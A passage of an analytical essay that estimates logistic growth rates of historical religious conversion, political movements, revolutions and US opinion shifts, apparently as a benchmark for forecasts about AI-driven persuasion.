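The historian Richard Bulliet's 1979 book *Conversion to Islam in the Medieval Period* dated conversions using family trees from medieval Muslim biographical dictionaries of scholars. An entry often lists the man's father, grandfather and earlier ancestors. In Iran, a chain of Muslim names often ends in a Persian one, and the family probably converted at about that point. Bulliet counted back 34 years for each generation, his estimate of the average gap between a man's birth and his son's. If a scholar was born in 900, and his grandfather Ahmad was the son of a man called Rustam, then Ahmad was born in about 832 and the family converted around that time.

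Bulliet dated the conversions of 469 Iranian families and added them up by date, which gave an S-shaped curve. Becker, Panin and colleagues (2025), in *Religion and Economic Development*, summarise the curve as 8% converted in 750, a century after the conquest, half in the decades after 840, and about 90% by the end of the tenth century. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Conversion ii. Of Iranians to Islam* gives 80% or more by about 950. The logistic growth rate, r, was therefore about 0.019 per year between 750 and 950, a little over half of Stark's rate for the early Christians.

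Bulliet found similar curves elsewhere. According to *The Long Shadow of Sasanian Christianity*, his figures for Iraq put Muslims in the majority only in the 880s and near 90% at the end of the tenth century, which also gives an r of about 0.019. Wasserstein (2012), in *Where have all the converts gone?*, counts the similarity between regions in Bulliet's favour. But the S shape is weaker evidence than it looks, because the running total of any events clustered around one period rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Conversions clustered in this way would produce the same curve even if converts had no influence on one another.

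Wasserstein also warns that many readers misunderstand the percentages. The dictionaries contain only Muslims, so every family in the sample eventually converted and the curve has to end at 100%. The figures are shares of the families that ever converted, although Becker and colleagues present them as shares of the population. In Iran, where almost everybody converted in the end, the difference is small. In Spain and Iraq, an unknown number of Christians and Jews never converted. If they made up half the population, Bulliet's 50% would mean that only a quarter of the country had converted.

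The samples are also small. The 469 Iranian families come from almost 6,000 biographies, and the Spanish curve depends on 154 out of about 7,000. The historian Mayte Penelas suggested enlarging the Spanish sample with men whose earliest named ancestor was 'Abd Allah, "servant of God". Under an eleventh-century manual, notaries were to write that name when a convert's father had an awkward foreign one. Wasserstein found 40 such men in a list of about 1,630 scholars, but concluded that the name was not a reliable sign of conversion.

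The most serious problem is that learned men lived in cities while most people farmed. Bulliet concluded in 2005 that his dates for Iran were biased towards the cities, and that allowing for the countryside could make them as much as a century later. Iraq had the same divide, and the town of Takrit still had a Christian majority in the mid-tenth century. The Iranian dictionaries also stop in 1130, and some of them in 1000, so a family that converted in 990 had little time to produce a famous scholar. Both biases make the curve finish too early, so the true r for Iran as a whole was probably below 0.019.

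### Why conquest did not bring quick conversion

Early Muslim rulers mostly did not try to convert their subjects. *Islamisation on the Iranian Periphery* describes governors in Iran and Central Asia who, with few exceptions, had little interest in mass conversion, and dissident sects that recruited much more actively, often in opposition to the caliphs. Conversion also reduced tax revenue, because non-Muslims paid a tax that Muslims did not. Becker and colleagues describe a study of Egypt's Christians, the Copts, by the economist Mohamed Saleh. Poorer Copts converted to escape the tax while richer ones paid it and remained Christian, so the Copts gradually became a prosperous minority. In Iran the effect of taxes is less clear, because some officials kept collecting the old taxes from converts and Muslims owed an alms tax.

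Becker and colleagues also give a social explanation. The Arab conquerors organised themselves by tribe and treated converts as second-class. Zoroastrians, who followed Iran's old state religion, excluded converts from the marriages, business and patronage that held Persian society together, so many converts moved to the conquerors' new cities. This fits Stark's account of conversion through personal ties, because Iranians had very few Muslim friends after the conquest. As Muslims became numerous, the pressure reversed, because Zoroastrians now risked being left without business partners or suitable matches for their children.

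Direct pressure did not reliably produce lasting conversions. Qutayba ibn Muslim, who conquered the lands around Bukhara and Samarkand between 706 and 712, destroyed local shrines, built mosques, made people share their homes with Arabs and paid two dirhams to anyone who came to Friday prayers. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica, many of the inhabitants gave up Islam as soon as his armies left. Saxons also relapsed under Charlemagne, whose law punished refusal of baptism with death.

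India is another test, because Muslim dynasties ruled some parts of it for much longer than others. The historian Richard Eaton points out that the most dramatic conversions happened in eastern Bengal and western Punjab, on the fringes of Muslim rule, while far fewer people converted in its heartland on the upper Ganges. If force or royal favour had been the main cause, conversion should have been more common in the heartland than on the fringes.

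Losing state support may have affected the size of a religion's following more than gaining it. Zoroastrianism had depended on the Persian kings, and when the Arabs overthrew them, some of its followers in Iraq became Christians. *The Long Shadow of Sasanian Christianity* raises the possibility that the number of Christians in Iraq rose in the early Islamic period.

### Missions in the Pacific

Conversion went much faster among the Austronesian peoples, who live from Madagascar through Indonesia to Tahiti and whose ancestors shared a language. In 2018 Joseph Watts and four colleagues compared 70 of these societies in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Several of the researchers had already built *Pulotu*, a database of 116 Austronesian cultures. It excludes cultures that a world religion had strongly influenced before anyone described them in detail.

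Watts's team tested three ideas about what affected how fast Austronesian societies converted to Christianity between 1668 and 1950, measuring how long it took for half of each society to become Christian (*The spread of Christianity in Austronesian societies*, 2019). If leaders drive conversion, societies with more political organisation should convert faster. If Christianity appeals to the poor because it promises equality, unequal societies should convert faster. Larger populations should take longer, because a new belief has more people to reach.

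Neighbouring or related societies are not independent cases. Two islands may have converted at the same speed because their people share ancestors or because one learned from the other. The team therefore used a family tree of languages to adjust for common descent, and distances between societies to adjust for borrowing. Neither adjustment made much difference. They also accounted for how isolated each society had been and when its missionaries arrived.

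It took an average of 30 years for at least half of a community to convert, Church Times (2018) reported. The time ranged from under a year to 205 years, according to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's *How Do Religious Ideologies Spread?* (2018). Small populations and those with political leaders converted fastest, while inequality had no reliable effect.

The value of r depends on how many people converted at the start, which the study does not report. Reaching half the population in 30 years requires an r of 0.15 if 1% converted at the start, or 0.23 if 0.1% did. The typical society therefore converted about five to seven times as fast as Stark's Roman Empire. The slowest, at 205 years, had an r between 0.022 and 0.034, similar to the rates in the Roman Empire and Iran.

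The logistic equation partly explains the effect of population size. If conversion starts with one person, half of a population of N has converted after ln(N − 1)/r years. With an r of 0.2, that is 35 years for an island of 1,000 people, 58 years for 100,000 and 92 years for 100 million. A large society can therefore take longer even if each believer is just as persuasive, so the 30-year figure should not be applied to a modern nation.

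Leaders had a more direct effect. Quentin Atkinson, one of the researchers, said in RNZ's *How Christianity spread rapidly across the Pacific* that some successful missionaries wrote openly about targeting chiefs. English missionaries landed in Tahiti in 1797 and made almost no converts for over a decade. In 1815 the chief Pomare II, who had taken their side, defeated his rivals in battle, and the island's public religion changed within a few years. Pomare already had authority among Tahitians, whereas Qutayba was a foreign general, which may explain much of why the conversions under Pomare lasted longer.

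The study cannot fully isolate the effect of leaders. Atkinson acknowledged that it is hard to separate the spread of Christianity from simultaneous colonisation, but he thought that comparing many societies averaged out some of the differences in colonial strategy. Conversion also became faster over time, perhaps because Pacific islanders increasingly did the missionary work themselves, as Tahitians did on Rarotonga. Almost every society in the sample had converted by the end, so the study provides much more evidence about how quickly missions succeeded than about how likely they were to fail.

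### Sub-Saharan Africa since 1900

Africa had both colonial rule and missions, and a far larger population than any in the Pacific study. Pew Research Center's *Tolerance and Tension* (2010) estimates that sub-Saharan Africa had about 7 million Christians and 11 million Muslims in 1900, together less than a quarter of the population. By 2010 it had 470 million Christians and 234 million Muslims. The number of Christians grew nearly 70-fold, partly because the whole population grew as much as elevenfold. The Christian share of the population rose about sixfold.

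Pew Research Center's *Religion in sub-Saharan Africa* puts the region's population at 62% Christian and 33% Muslim in 2020. Since Christians can have been no more than about 10% in 1900, their r over the 120 years was at least 0.023. The Muslim r was at least 0.008. Even the recent figures are rough. Pew's newer report implies about 530 million Christians in 2010, some 60 million more than its earlier one, and the estimates for 1900 must be far less certain.

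The Christian figure understates how quickly people left traditional religions for Christianity, because it counts Muslims as potential recruits, and Pew's survey found virtually no net switching between the two faiths. Among non-Muslims, Christians rose from about 11% to 93%, an r of 0.038. That is close to Stark's rate for Rome, so the same change would have taken about as long there. The Christian share grew by less than half a percentage point from 2010 to 2020, since few people outside the two religions remain to convert.

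| Case | Share of adherents | r per year | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christians in the Roman Empire, 312–400 | 10% to between 50% and 90% | 0.025–0.050 | 88–176 |
| Muslims in Iran, 750–950 | 8% to 80% of eventual converts | 0.019 | 230 |
| Muslims in Iraq, about 885–1000 | 50% to 90% of eventual converts | 0.019 | 230 |
| Christians in a typical Austronesian society, over 30 years | 0.1–1% to 50% | 0.15–0.23 | 19–29 |
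| Christians in sub-Saharan Africa, 1900–2020 | at most 10% to 62% | at least 0.023 | at most 194 |
| Muslims in sub-Saharan Africa, 1900–2020 | at most 15% to 33% | at least 0.008 | at most 525 |

Colonial power explains only part of this. Missions ran many of the schools, so parents who wanted their children to read often had to deal with a church. But the Muslim share at least doubled, even though nominally Christian European governments ruled for much of that time. In northern Nigeria, British officials restricted missionaries to avoid offending Muslim rulers. The anthropologist Robin Horton argued in 1971 that Africans had their own reasons to change. Most traditional religions already had a remote supreme god, but people dealt daily with local spirits. As trade and migration drew people out of their villages, the god of the whole world became more relevant and the spirits less so. Horton's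 theory helps explain why both religions grew, but not why a particular village chose one over the other.

### Joining and believing

All these rates measure membership, and people could often join without changing much else. Iceland's assembly, for example, agreed in about 1000 that everyone would accept baptism. Membership went from a minority to the whole population in one summer, which would give an absurdly high r. But according to Ari Thorgilsson, who wrote the country's first history a century later, people could still sacrifice in private if nobody witnessed it. The assembly withdrew this concession a few years later.

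The historian Ramsay MacMullen compared the size of surviving churches in the Roman Empire with the size of the towns around them and estimated that the churches could hold only about 5% of the inhabitants. If he is right, most people whom historians count as fourth-century Christians did not attend a weekly service. They may have worshipped at the tombs of martyrs or at home, but many must have had little contact with a priest.

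It was also hard to tell who counted as a convert in early Islamic Iran. Encyclopaedia Iranica describes the Khorramdinis, a sect whose followers used mosques and the Quran but ignored many of the rules. Tax collectors did not know how to classify groups like them. In Samarkand in the 720s, a governor named Ashras accepted conversions as valid only if the converts were circumcised, performed the rituals correctly and could read the Quran. *The Long Shadow of Sasanian Christianity* avoids the word "conversion" altogether, partly because it suggests a modern Protestant idea of a change of heart.

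Private belief often followed public conversion a generation later. A man who became Muslim for a job or a tax break might keep his old customs, but he gave his son a Muslim name and the son grew up among Muslims. Bulliet's method therefore records when a family began to raise its children in the new religion, which may be a better guide to lasting change than the father's declaration.

Older practices can survive for many generations after conversion. In seventh-century Northumbria, baptised villagers turned to charms and amulets during an outbreak of plague, and the monk Cuthbert rode out to correct them. Pew interviewed more than 25,000 people in 19 African countries in 2008 and 2009. In most of the countries, at least nine in ten people called themselves Christian or Muslim, but in Tanzania, Mali, Senegal and South Africa, more than half believed that sacrifices to ancestors or spirits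 could protect them from harm. Fewer than half the people in those four countries would count as converts if conversion required giving up that belief.

In Fiji, where most chiefs and their people became Methodists in the nineteenth century, *God's mind on morality* describes a similar mixture. Methodism is central to many indigenous Fijians' identity, but older ideas persist in medicine, the authority of chiefs and people's ties to ancestral land. Pentecostal preachers, who arrived more recently, call the ancestral gods devils and treat the traditional practices as witchcraft, which suggests that Fijians have not stopped believing in those gods.

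## Political movements and revolutions

Between May 1928 and July 1932, the Nazi Party's share of the German vote rose from 2.6% to 37.3%. None of the religions described so far grew from the fringe to a third of a large country that quickly, and people who warn about persuasive AI sometimes cite Hitler as evidence of how far a gifted speaker can sway a nation. Political movements can grow faster than religions partly because they require less of most supporters. A voter can change parties quickly and keep the same friends, food and marriage plans. A movement can also take over a state long before most people agree with it, and a government that looks popular can lose its visible support within weeks.

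### How fast the Nazis grew

The two elections were 4.2 years apart. The logit of 2.6% is −3.623 and the logit of 37.3% is −0.519, so

r = (−0.519 + 3.623) / 4.2 = 0.74

per year, about 22 times Stark's rate for early Christianity. A belief that kept up this speed would go from 10% to 90% of a population in about six years. Counting all eligible voters, instead of only those who turned out, lowers both shares but leaves r at about 0.74.

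The average hides large differences between one election and the next.

| Period | Nazi share of the vote | r per year |
|---|---|---|
| December 1924 – May 1928 | 3.0% to 2.6% | −0.04 |
| May 1928 – September 1930 | 2.6% to 18.3% | 0.92 |
| September 1930 – July 1932 | 18.3% to 37.3% | 0.52 |
| July – November 1932 | 37.3% to 33.1% | −0.69 |
| November 1932 – March 1933 | 33.1% to 43.9% | 1.4 |

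The Nazi vote's logistic growth rate, r, falls by almost half, to 0.39 per year, if measured from December 1924 instead of May 1928. The logistic curve also failed its first test, the November 1932 election, where it predicted 42% for the party when extended from July. The party got 33%. Its vote rebounded in March 1933, but by then Hitler was in office, his government was jailing Communists, and his stormtroopers were attacking opponents in the streets.

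Party membership had grown even faster when the movement was tiny. According to Historisches Lexikon Bayerns, an encyclopedia of Bavarian history, the party's forerunner had 195 members at the start of 1920, and the party had about 55,000 in November 1923. Membership therefore doubled about every six months, an r of about 1.5. Then Hitler's coup attempt in Munich failed and the authorities banned the party. Some activists set up secret cells or joined other right-wing groups until Hitler refounded the party in 1925. The figures in German History in Documents and Images' *NSDAP Membership 1929-1945* begin in 1929 with about 100,000 members, less than twice the 1923 total. Membership rose about fivefold between early 1930 and May 1932, an r of roughly 0.7, which is close to the growth rate of the party's vote.

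### What moved German voters

Germany lost more than a quarter of its national product between 1929 and 1932. In *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler*, King, Rosen and colleagues (2008) argue that voters reacted much as voters elsewhere do in a slump, by abandoning the parties in charge. Most social groups swung towards the Nazis by similar amounts, as usually happens when a party gains nationally.

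The exceptions show how the Depression mattered. People who had lost their jobs, or were likely to, turned disproportionately to the Communists. The Nazis did best among people whom the slump impoverished without putting them out of work, such as shopkeepers, self-employed professionals, domestic servants and those who helped in a family business. This was especially true in Protestant areas, since the Catholic Church gave poorer Catholics reasons to stay with its own party, the Zentrum. The ballot was secret, so King and colleagues had to infer how each group voted from district totals, and their estimates are considerably uncertain. They were trying to explain why some groups swung further than others, and say little about what moved all of them together.

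The collapse of Danatbank, one of Germany's largest banks, in July 1931 provides more direct evidence that hardship won the Nazis votes. Incomes fell by 6 to 8 points more in towns that depended on the bank than in the average town, and the Nazi vote share there rose by up to 2.5 points more. The party gained 19 points nationally between the elections of 1930 and July 1932, but a comparison between towns cannot measure the effect of a slump that hit all of them at once.

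Hardship cannot be the whole explanation, because American output fell about as much as Germany's and the extreme right there stayed small. *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* compares countries and links right-wing extremism to long slumps, rather than one or two bad years, and to the voting system. German elections were so proportional that the Nazis won 12 seats in 1928 with 2.6% of the vote. Older prejudices probably helped them too. The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found that towns whose inhabitants had murdered Jews during the Black Death gave the Nazis more votes in 1928 than similar towns without such killings. With Shanker Satyanath, they also found that people joined the party faster in towns with more clubs and associations, where a new member had more people to recruit. Radio seems to have cost Hitler votes until 1933, while governments hostile to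 him controlled it.

The best evidence of who switched to the Nazis is the collapse of rival parties. From 1928 to July 1932, the main conservative party and the two liberal parties fell from about 28% of the vote to 8%, and the many small parties fell from about 14% to 3%. Together they lost 31 points, while the Nazis gained 35. The Socialist, Communist and Catholic parties together lost only about four points, from 56% to 52%. Among voters outside these three camps, the Nazi share rose from 6% to 77%, so by July 1932 the Nazis had already won most of the voters readily available to them. That may be why their growth stopped in November.

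Nobody polled German voters before 1933, so there is no direct measure of how many of these people the Nazis persuaded and how many already agreed with them. The conservative DNVP was already nationalist, hostile to the republic and largely antisemitic. If all eight points it lost went to Hitler, they would account for less than a quarter of his gain. The rest came from people who had voted for other parties or had not voted at all, and they may have wanted a strong government, revenge for the Versailles treaty, higher farm prices or simply a change. In a summary reproduced in Swissinfo's *Vote for Hitler “normal” in economic context*, King and colleagues say that opinion also shifted towards nationalism and antisemitism, but votes cannot show by how much. The r of 0.74 therefore measures how fast votes changed, and Germans probably came to accept Nazi ideas more slowly.

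### Taking power without a majority

Hitler never won a majority in a free election. At his peak, in July 1932, 31% of eligible Germans voted for his party. President Hindenburg appointed him chancellor on 30 January 1933, less than three months after the party lost two million votes.

The party then gained members much faster in power than it had by campaigning. It had 900,000 members when Hitler took office, according to TheArticle's *Who were the Nazis?*, a review of a book by the political scientist Jürgen Falter. Another 1.75 million had joined by the end of April, an r of about 4.5, and the party then stopped admitting most applicants. Older members called the newcomers *Märzgefallene*, a sarcastic term for March converts. Falter's *Die „Märzgefallenen“ von 1933* (2013) describes how they soon outnumbered everyone else in the party. The National Interest's *The Truth About Hitler's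 Army* reports that Falter found no evidence that the party forced people to join, and that careerism became an increasingly common motive. A civil servant who joined in March 1933 may have believed no more of the programme than he had in January. Even in 1945, after twelve years of dictatorship, only about one in seven eligible voters belonged to the party.

The Bolsheviks needed even fewer supporters. When the Tsar fell in February 1917, they had roughly 24,000 members in a country of more than 150 million people. Estimates of their membership in October range from about 200,000 to 400,000, which gives an r between 3.2 and 4.2. Even the highest estimate is fewer than three people in a thousand. Their supporters were concentrated in the factories, the garrisons and the Baltic fleet, close to the buildings they had to seize.

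Elections to the Constituent Assembly, which was to write Russia's new constitution, began less than three weeks after the Bolsheviks took power. The historian Oliver Radkey pieced together the surviving returns and found that the Bolsheviks won about 24% of the vote, while the Socialist Revolutionaries, who drew most of their support from peasants, won about 40%. The Bolsheviks did far better in the places that mattered militarily, winning nearly half the vote in Petrograd and Moscow and a majority among soldiers on the fronts nearest the two cities. The Assembly met only once, in January 1918, and the Bolsheviks closed it the next day.

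The Bolsheviks took power much faster than they changed people's beliefs. After two decades of closing churches, arresting priests and teaching atheism in schools, the Soviet government asked about religion in its 1937 census. About 57% of people aged 16 or over said they were believers, even though admitting it was dangerous. The government suppressed the results and arrested several of the officials who ran the census.

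Forecasting that AI will help a small group take power is therefore different from forecasting that it will change most people's beliefs, and the Bolsheviks' growth rate is evidence only for the first. Their case does show that it matters a great deal whom a movement persuades, since converts in the Petrograd garrison were more useful to Lenin than a far larger number in Siberia.

### Crowds and thresholds

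Some of the fastest changes in history involve people who act differently without having changed their minds. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the American sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how this can happen. He gave each person a threshold, the share of a group that must act before that person will. Someone with a threshold of zero will start a riot alone, while a cautious person may wait for 80% of the crowd.

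Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, then the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 riot. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, only the first person riots, because everyone else needs at least two rioters before joining. A newspaper would describe a mob in one square and a lone troublemaker in the other, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

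More generally, let p(t) be the share of people who have joined by step t, and let F(p) be the share whose threshold is p or lower. Then

p(t + 1) = F(p(t))

and the crowd stops growing when F(p) = p. Granovetter tried a bell curve of thresholds with an average of 25. While the standard deviation is below about 12.2, the riot stops at six people or fewer. Slightly above that, it stops only when nearly everyone has joined. At the lower value there is a gap in the crowd, since 6% of people have thresholds of 6 or less and nobody else is quite ready to move. Spreading the thresholds out a little fills the gap.

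Chance can also give two cities with identical opinions very different histories. If a city has equal numbers of people at every threshold from 0 to 99, and crowds of 100 form at random, 37% of the crowds contain nobody willing to start. Another 14% contain exactly one such person and nobody willing to be second. So more than half of the crowds produce one rioter or none, although everyone would riot in a crowd with exactly one person at each threshold.

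Thresholds describe what people do, which may differ from what they think is right. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom disapproved of stealing cars but went along because they would have lost status by refusing. Thresholds also differ from conformist transmission, in which people adopt a belief because the majority holds it. A protester who waits for a crowd may have held the same opinion for years and only feel safer joining one.

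The model is of little use when people are all responding to the same outside event rather than to each other. Granovetter borrowed an example from Max Weber, in which pedestrians all put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain. He suggested the spread of Nazi membership as a possible application of the model, but the Depression was also a shared outside event, and millions of Germans may have turned to the party independently as their incomes fell. National vote totals alone cannot show whether people did that or followed others, which is another reason not to read the Nazi r as a measure of how contagious the ideas were.

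### Opinions that people hide

Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used a similar mechanism to explain why revolutions surprise almost everybody, including their leaders. He argued that people hide their dislike of a government, a behavior known as preference falsification, for as long as the opposition looks weak.

In his model, each person has a private preference x between 0, complete support for the government, and 1, complete support for the opposition. People choose in public between the two sides by weighing the rewards and punishments against the discomfort of lying. If they expect a share S of the public to side with the opposition, they will side with it too when

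F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

Here F is the reward for supporting the opposition and f is the reward for supporting the government. Each rises with the size of its side. N is the satisfaction of being honest. Someone who hates the government will switch when S is small, while someone who is only mildly discontented will wait until S is large.

In one of Kuran's examples, a fifth of the population privately wants the opposition to win outright, yet everyone publicly supports the government. This can last indefinitely. But if people come to expect that more than 15% will side with the opposition, those who hate the government most switch first, their numbers encourage others to switch, and this continues until no one publicly supports the government. Nobody's private opinion changes. Rising discontent makes such a collapse more likely, but the collapse starts only if people change their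 estimate of how many others will join in, or if the rewards and punishments change.

Iran in 1978 is Kuran's main case. The CIA concluded in September 1977 that the Shah's position was secure, 16 months before he fled. Ayatollah Khomeini publicly promised victory but told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Kuran argues that Iranians had been hiding their views for years. When the Shah founded a single official party, most politically prominent people hurried to join, and many later said they had resented joining. The Shah then eased censorship and allowed some open trials, partly to forestall American criticism of his human rights record. These changes let people see how many others opposed him. More than a tenth of the population marched on 10 and 11 December 1978.

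Kuran applied the theory to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991). The clearest example is Leipzig, where about 6,000 people marched on 25 September 1989 and about 70,000 two weeks later, when the police did not shoot. The economist Susanne Lohmann puts the peak at more than 300,000 on 6 November, three days before the Berlin Wall opened. Leipzig had about 530,000 inhabitants. If we treat every marcher as a resident who had just converted, r is around 40 a year, more than a thousand times the rate for early Christianity. This is an exaggeration, partly because many marchers came from outside the city, but mainly because joining a march doesn't mean that someone has just changed their beliefs.

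News of opposition successes in other countries also made people think their own opposition was more likely to win. The Nation's *History Didn’t Bring Down the Berlin Wall—Activists Did* traces the sequence from marches in Hungary in the spring, through Solidarity's election victory in Poland that summer, to the student march in Prague little more than a week after the Wall opened. One-party rule in Czechoslovakia was over by the end of November. Because they had seen these successes, people in Prague needed much less time to end one-party rule than people in Warsaw had.

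The historian Stephen Kotkin gives the crowds less credit, arguing that the communist establishments brought themselves down. He compared East Germany to a Ponzi scheme that ended in a bank run. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought this account left out the opposition. But a bank run is also a threshold process, because each depositor withdraws money for fear that others will. Kotkin's account differs from Kuran's mainly over whether officials' or citizens' loss of confidence mattered.

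### Could anyone have seen it coming?

The theory that a hidden majority explains sudden revolutions risks being untestable, because after a government falls, a historian can always say that people had secretly disliked it. The theory can be tested only if someone can find those hidden opinions beforehand.

Some surveys measured political opinion in Eastern Europe under communist rule. In the early 1980s, interviewers asked travellers from five communist countries how they would vote in a free election, and the communists got at most about a tenth of the vote. Governments also ran their own polls. The bulletin that reported Czechoslovakia's polls carried a reminder to researchers not to show it even to friends. A youth research institute in Leipzig recorded a steep fall in young people's attachment to the East German state in the late 1980s.

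The first free elections matched the travellers' answers in three of the five countries. Former communists won 16% of the vote in East Germany in 1990, 13% in Czechoslovakia and 11% in Hungary. But they won 47% in Bulgaria, and in Romania a front led largely by former communist officials took about two thirds. The interviews misjudged these two countries, probably because people who could travel to the West were not typical. Hidden opposition was real, but it varied a great deal between countries whose governments had all claimed nearly unanimous support.

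Researchers can now study hidden opinions with a list experiment. Half the respondents see a list of, say, three politicians and report only how many they support. The other half see the same list with one sensitive name added. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates support for that person without anyone having to reveal an opinion. When Timothy Frye and three colleagues tried this with Vladimir Putin in early 2015, they estimated his support at about 80%, within ten points of what Russians said when asked directly. A high approval rating in an authoritarian country may be mostly sincere. Such cases are as important for testing Kuran's theory as those where approval was insincere.

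In *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?* (2004), the sociologist Charles Kurzman agrees that Iranians watched one another closely and that very few would have admitted to opposing the Shah in 1977. But he argues that many changed their minds during the revolution itself, rather than revealing opinions they already held. Mehdi Bazargan, a prominent liberal, still favoured a constitutional monarchy in September 1978 and sided with Khomeini a month later. A left-wing woman who was amazed by the size of a demonstration decided that Islam must be a great religion. Kurzman also doubts that looser repression set off the revolution, because Iranians still feared the army until the last days. He argues that even a perfectly anonymous survey would have failed, since people could not have said what they would do in a situation they had never imagined.

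Kuran's own theory implies that interviews conducted after a revolution exaggerate how much opposition had been hidden. By then it is safer to claim to have always opposed the old regime, so people date their change of heart too early. Kurzman's evidence also consists largely of interviews and memoirs, but his witnesses admit that they changed their minds, which is less flattering and therefore more believable. The Leipzig youth surveys suggest that both men are partly right, since private opinion in East Germany shifted over a few years and public behaviour over a few weeks.

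Thresholds are harder to measure than opinions. The most careful early attempt, which Granovetter describes, was David Dozier's study of family planning in 23 Korean villages. Dozier inferred the thresholds of women in 18 villages from the order in which they adopted contraception, related those thresholds to the women's characteristics, and used the results to predict adoption in the other five villages. The threshold model beat ordinary statistical methods only when the characteristics explained more than half the variation in thresholds, and some of those characteristics could not have been measured in advance. Nobody has comparable data on thresholds in a dictatorship.

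Forecasters have been better at identifying fragile governments than at predicting when they will fall. The sociologist Randall Collins, writing for History News Network, contrasts revolutions that begin when crowds reach a tipping point with those that follow a long breakdown of the state. He used the second idea to predict the Soviet collapse years in advance, from slow pressures such as the cost of holding an empire together, but his prediction allowed for a process of several decades. East Germans had no better idea of the timing. Kuran had a question added to a survey of them in early 1990, asking whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution. Only 5% said yes, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise.

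## Changes in public opinion measured by surveys

Where people can answer safely, pollsters have asked new samples of the population the same questions for decades. These surveys measure stated opinion directly, rather than inferring it from names, votes or crowds, and they are the closest historical match for the experiments on AI persuasion.

### Same-sex marriage in the United States

In March 1996 Gallup asked Americans whether the law should recognise marriages between same-sex couples, with the same rights as traditional marriages, and 27% said yes. In May 2021, 70% did. Gallup (2026) lists the polls in between. The logits of the two shares are −0.995 and 0.847, and the polls were 25.2 years apart, so

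r = (0.847 + 0.995) / 25.2 = 0.073

per year. That is about twice Stark's estimate for early Christianity and a tenth of the rate at which Germans turned to the Nazi Party between 1928 and 1932. A belief that spreads at this speed goes from 10% to 90% of a population in 60 years.

Support for same-sex marriage grew unevenly. It was 40% in May 2009 and 60% in May 2015, so r was 0.045 for the first 13 years and 0.135 for the next six. Single polls are an unreliable measure of the pace. Gallup found 44% in May 2010, 53% a year later and 48% that December. Earlier questions in a survey also affect the answers. In May 2004, 42% said yes after answering other questions about gay rights, but two months later, without those questions, only 32% did. Some of that gap is sampling error, because Gallup asked only half its sample the question in July. Still, a ten-point gain in the trend itself had taken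 about nine years.

Support has since fallen from a peak of 71% in 2022 and 2023 to 65% in May 2026, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026). Each poll has a margin of error of about four points, so the fall is only just larger than chance could produce, but the figure has dropped every year since 2023. If support had kept growing at its 1996 to 2021 rate, it would now be 77%.

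Most of the fall in support for same-sex marriage came from Republicans, whose support dropped from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026. That is an r of −0.18, more than twice as fast as support had risen nationally. Support fell six points among independents, to 67%, and stayed at 87% among Democrats. Some of the Republican drop may reflect a change in who calls themselves a Republican. If opponents of same-sex marriage joined the party and supporters left it, Republican support would fall without anyone changing their mind.

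### Americans with no religion

Using the General Social Survey, which academics have run since 1972, the sociologists Michael Hout and Claude Fischer found that 7% of American adults claimed no religion in 1987 and 20% in 2012, an r of 0.048. According to The Jerusalem Post, Pew's much larger studies found 16% in 2007, 23% in 2014 and 29% in 2023–24. On those figures, r was 0.063 from 2007 to 2014. It then fell to 0.034, the same as Stark's rate for the early Christians.

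Pew Research Center interviewed participants by telephone in 2007 and 2014, but so few people now answer that in 2023 it mailed invitations to random addresses instead. People may be more willing to report having no religion on a form than to an interviewer. If so, the new method exaggerated the rise in the share of people with no religion after 2014, and that rise slowed more sharply than the surveys show.

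Growth then more or less stopped. Pew Research Center's *Religious affiliation* reports 28% in its 2026 survey. PRRI, a research institute, surveyed 40,000 adults in 2025 and also found 28%, up from 21% in 2013 but almost the same as in 2024. Extending Pew's 2007–2014 growth would have produced a forecast of about 38% for 2026.

It is unclear whether this is a ceiling or a pause. Christianity Daily's *Gallup* reports that Gallup's series reached a record 24% in 2025 after four years at 21% or 22%. There has been a pause before. According to National Catholic Reporter, the Christian share of the population fell from 90% to about 80% around 1990, held steady for more than a decade, and then began to fall again.

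Pew also asks people which religion they grew up in. It calls a change from that religion "religious switching" rather than "conversion", because people move in every direction and often without any ceremony (Pew Research Center, 2025). About 56% of adults still identify with their childhood religion, according to The Wild Hunt's *Conversion and Modern Spiritual Seeking* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Catholicism in U.S. loses more people than it gains from 'religious switching'* reports that six people have left Christianity for each one who joined. For Catholicism the ratio is 8.4 to one. The unaffiliated have gained 5.9 people for each one they lost. These ratios are compatible with a plateau, because they cover everyone alive today, including people who left a church in the 1970s.

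### Replacement and changes of mind

A national figure can rise even if no adult ever changes their mind, because older people die and younger ones with other views take their place. Researchers call this generational replacement. To separate it from changes of mind, they follow generations, meaning everyone born in a given range of years, from one survey to the next. If generation g makes up a share w of the adult population and a share p of that generation holds the belief, the national figure is the sum of w × p over all generations. The change between two surveys then splits into two parts:

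change = Σ (w₂ − w₁) p₁ + Σ w₂ (p₂ − p₁)

The left-hand sum is the change due to replacement, since it varies the mix of generations while holding their views fixed. The right-hand sum is the change within generations. The first survey did not record the views of people who came of age after it, so their whole contribution counts as replacement.

Pew's studies of 2007 and 2014 give a small worked example. The population shares are approximate.

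| Year of birth | Share of adults, 2007 | Share of adults, 2014 | No religion, 2007 | No religion, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1946 | 20% | 13% | 9% | 11% |
| 1946–1964 | 34% | 31% | 14% | 17% |
| 1965–1980 | 29% | 27% | 19% | 23% |
| 1981–1989 | 17% | 16% | 25% | 34% |
| 1990–1996 | – | 13% | – | 36% |

Multiplying across gives 16.3% for 2007 and 23.0% for 2014. If the older generations had all kept their 2007 views while the population changed, the 2014 figure would have been

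0.13 × 9 + 0.31 × 14 + 0.27 × 19 + 0.16 × 25 + 0.13 × 36 = 19.3%

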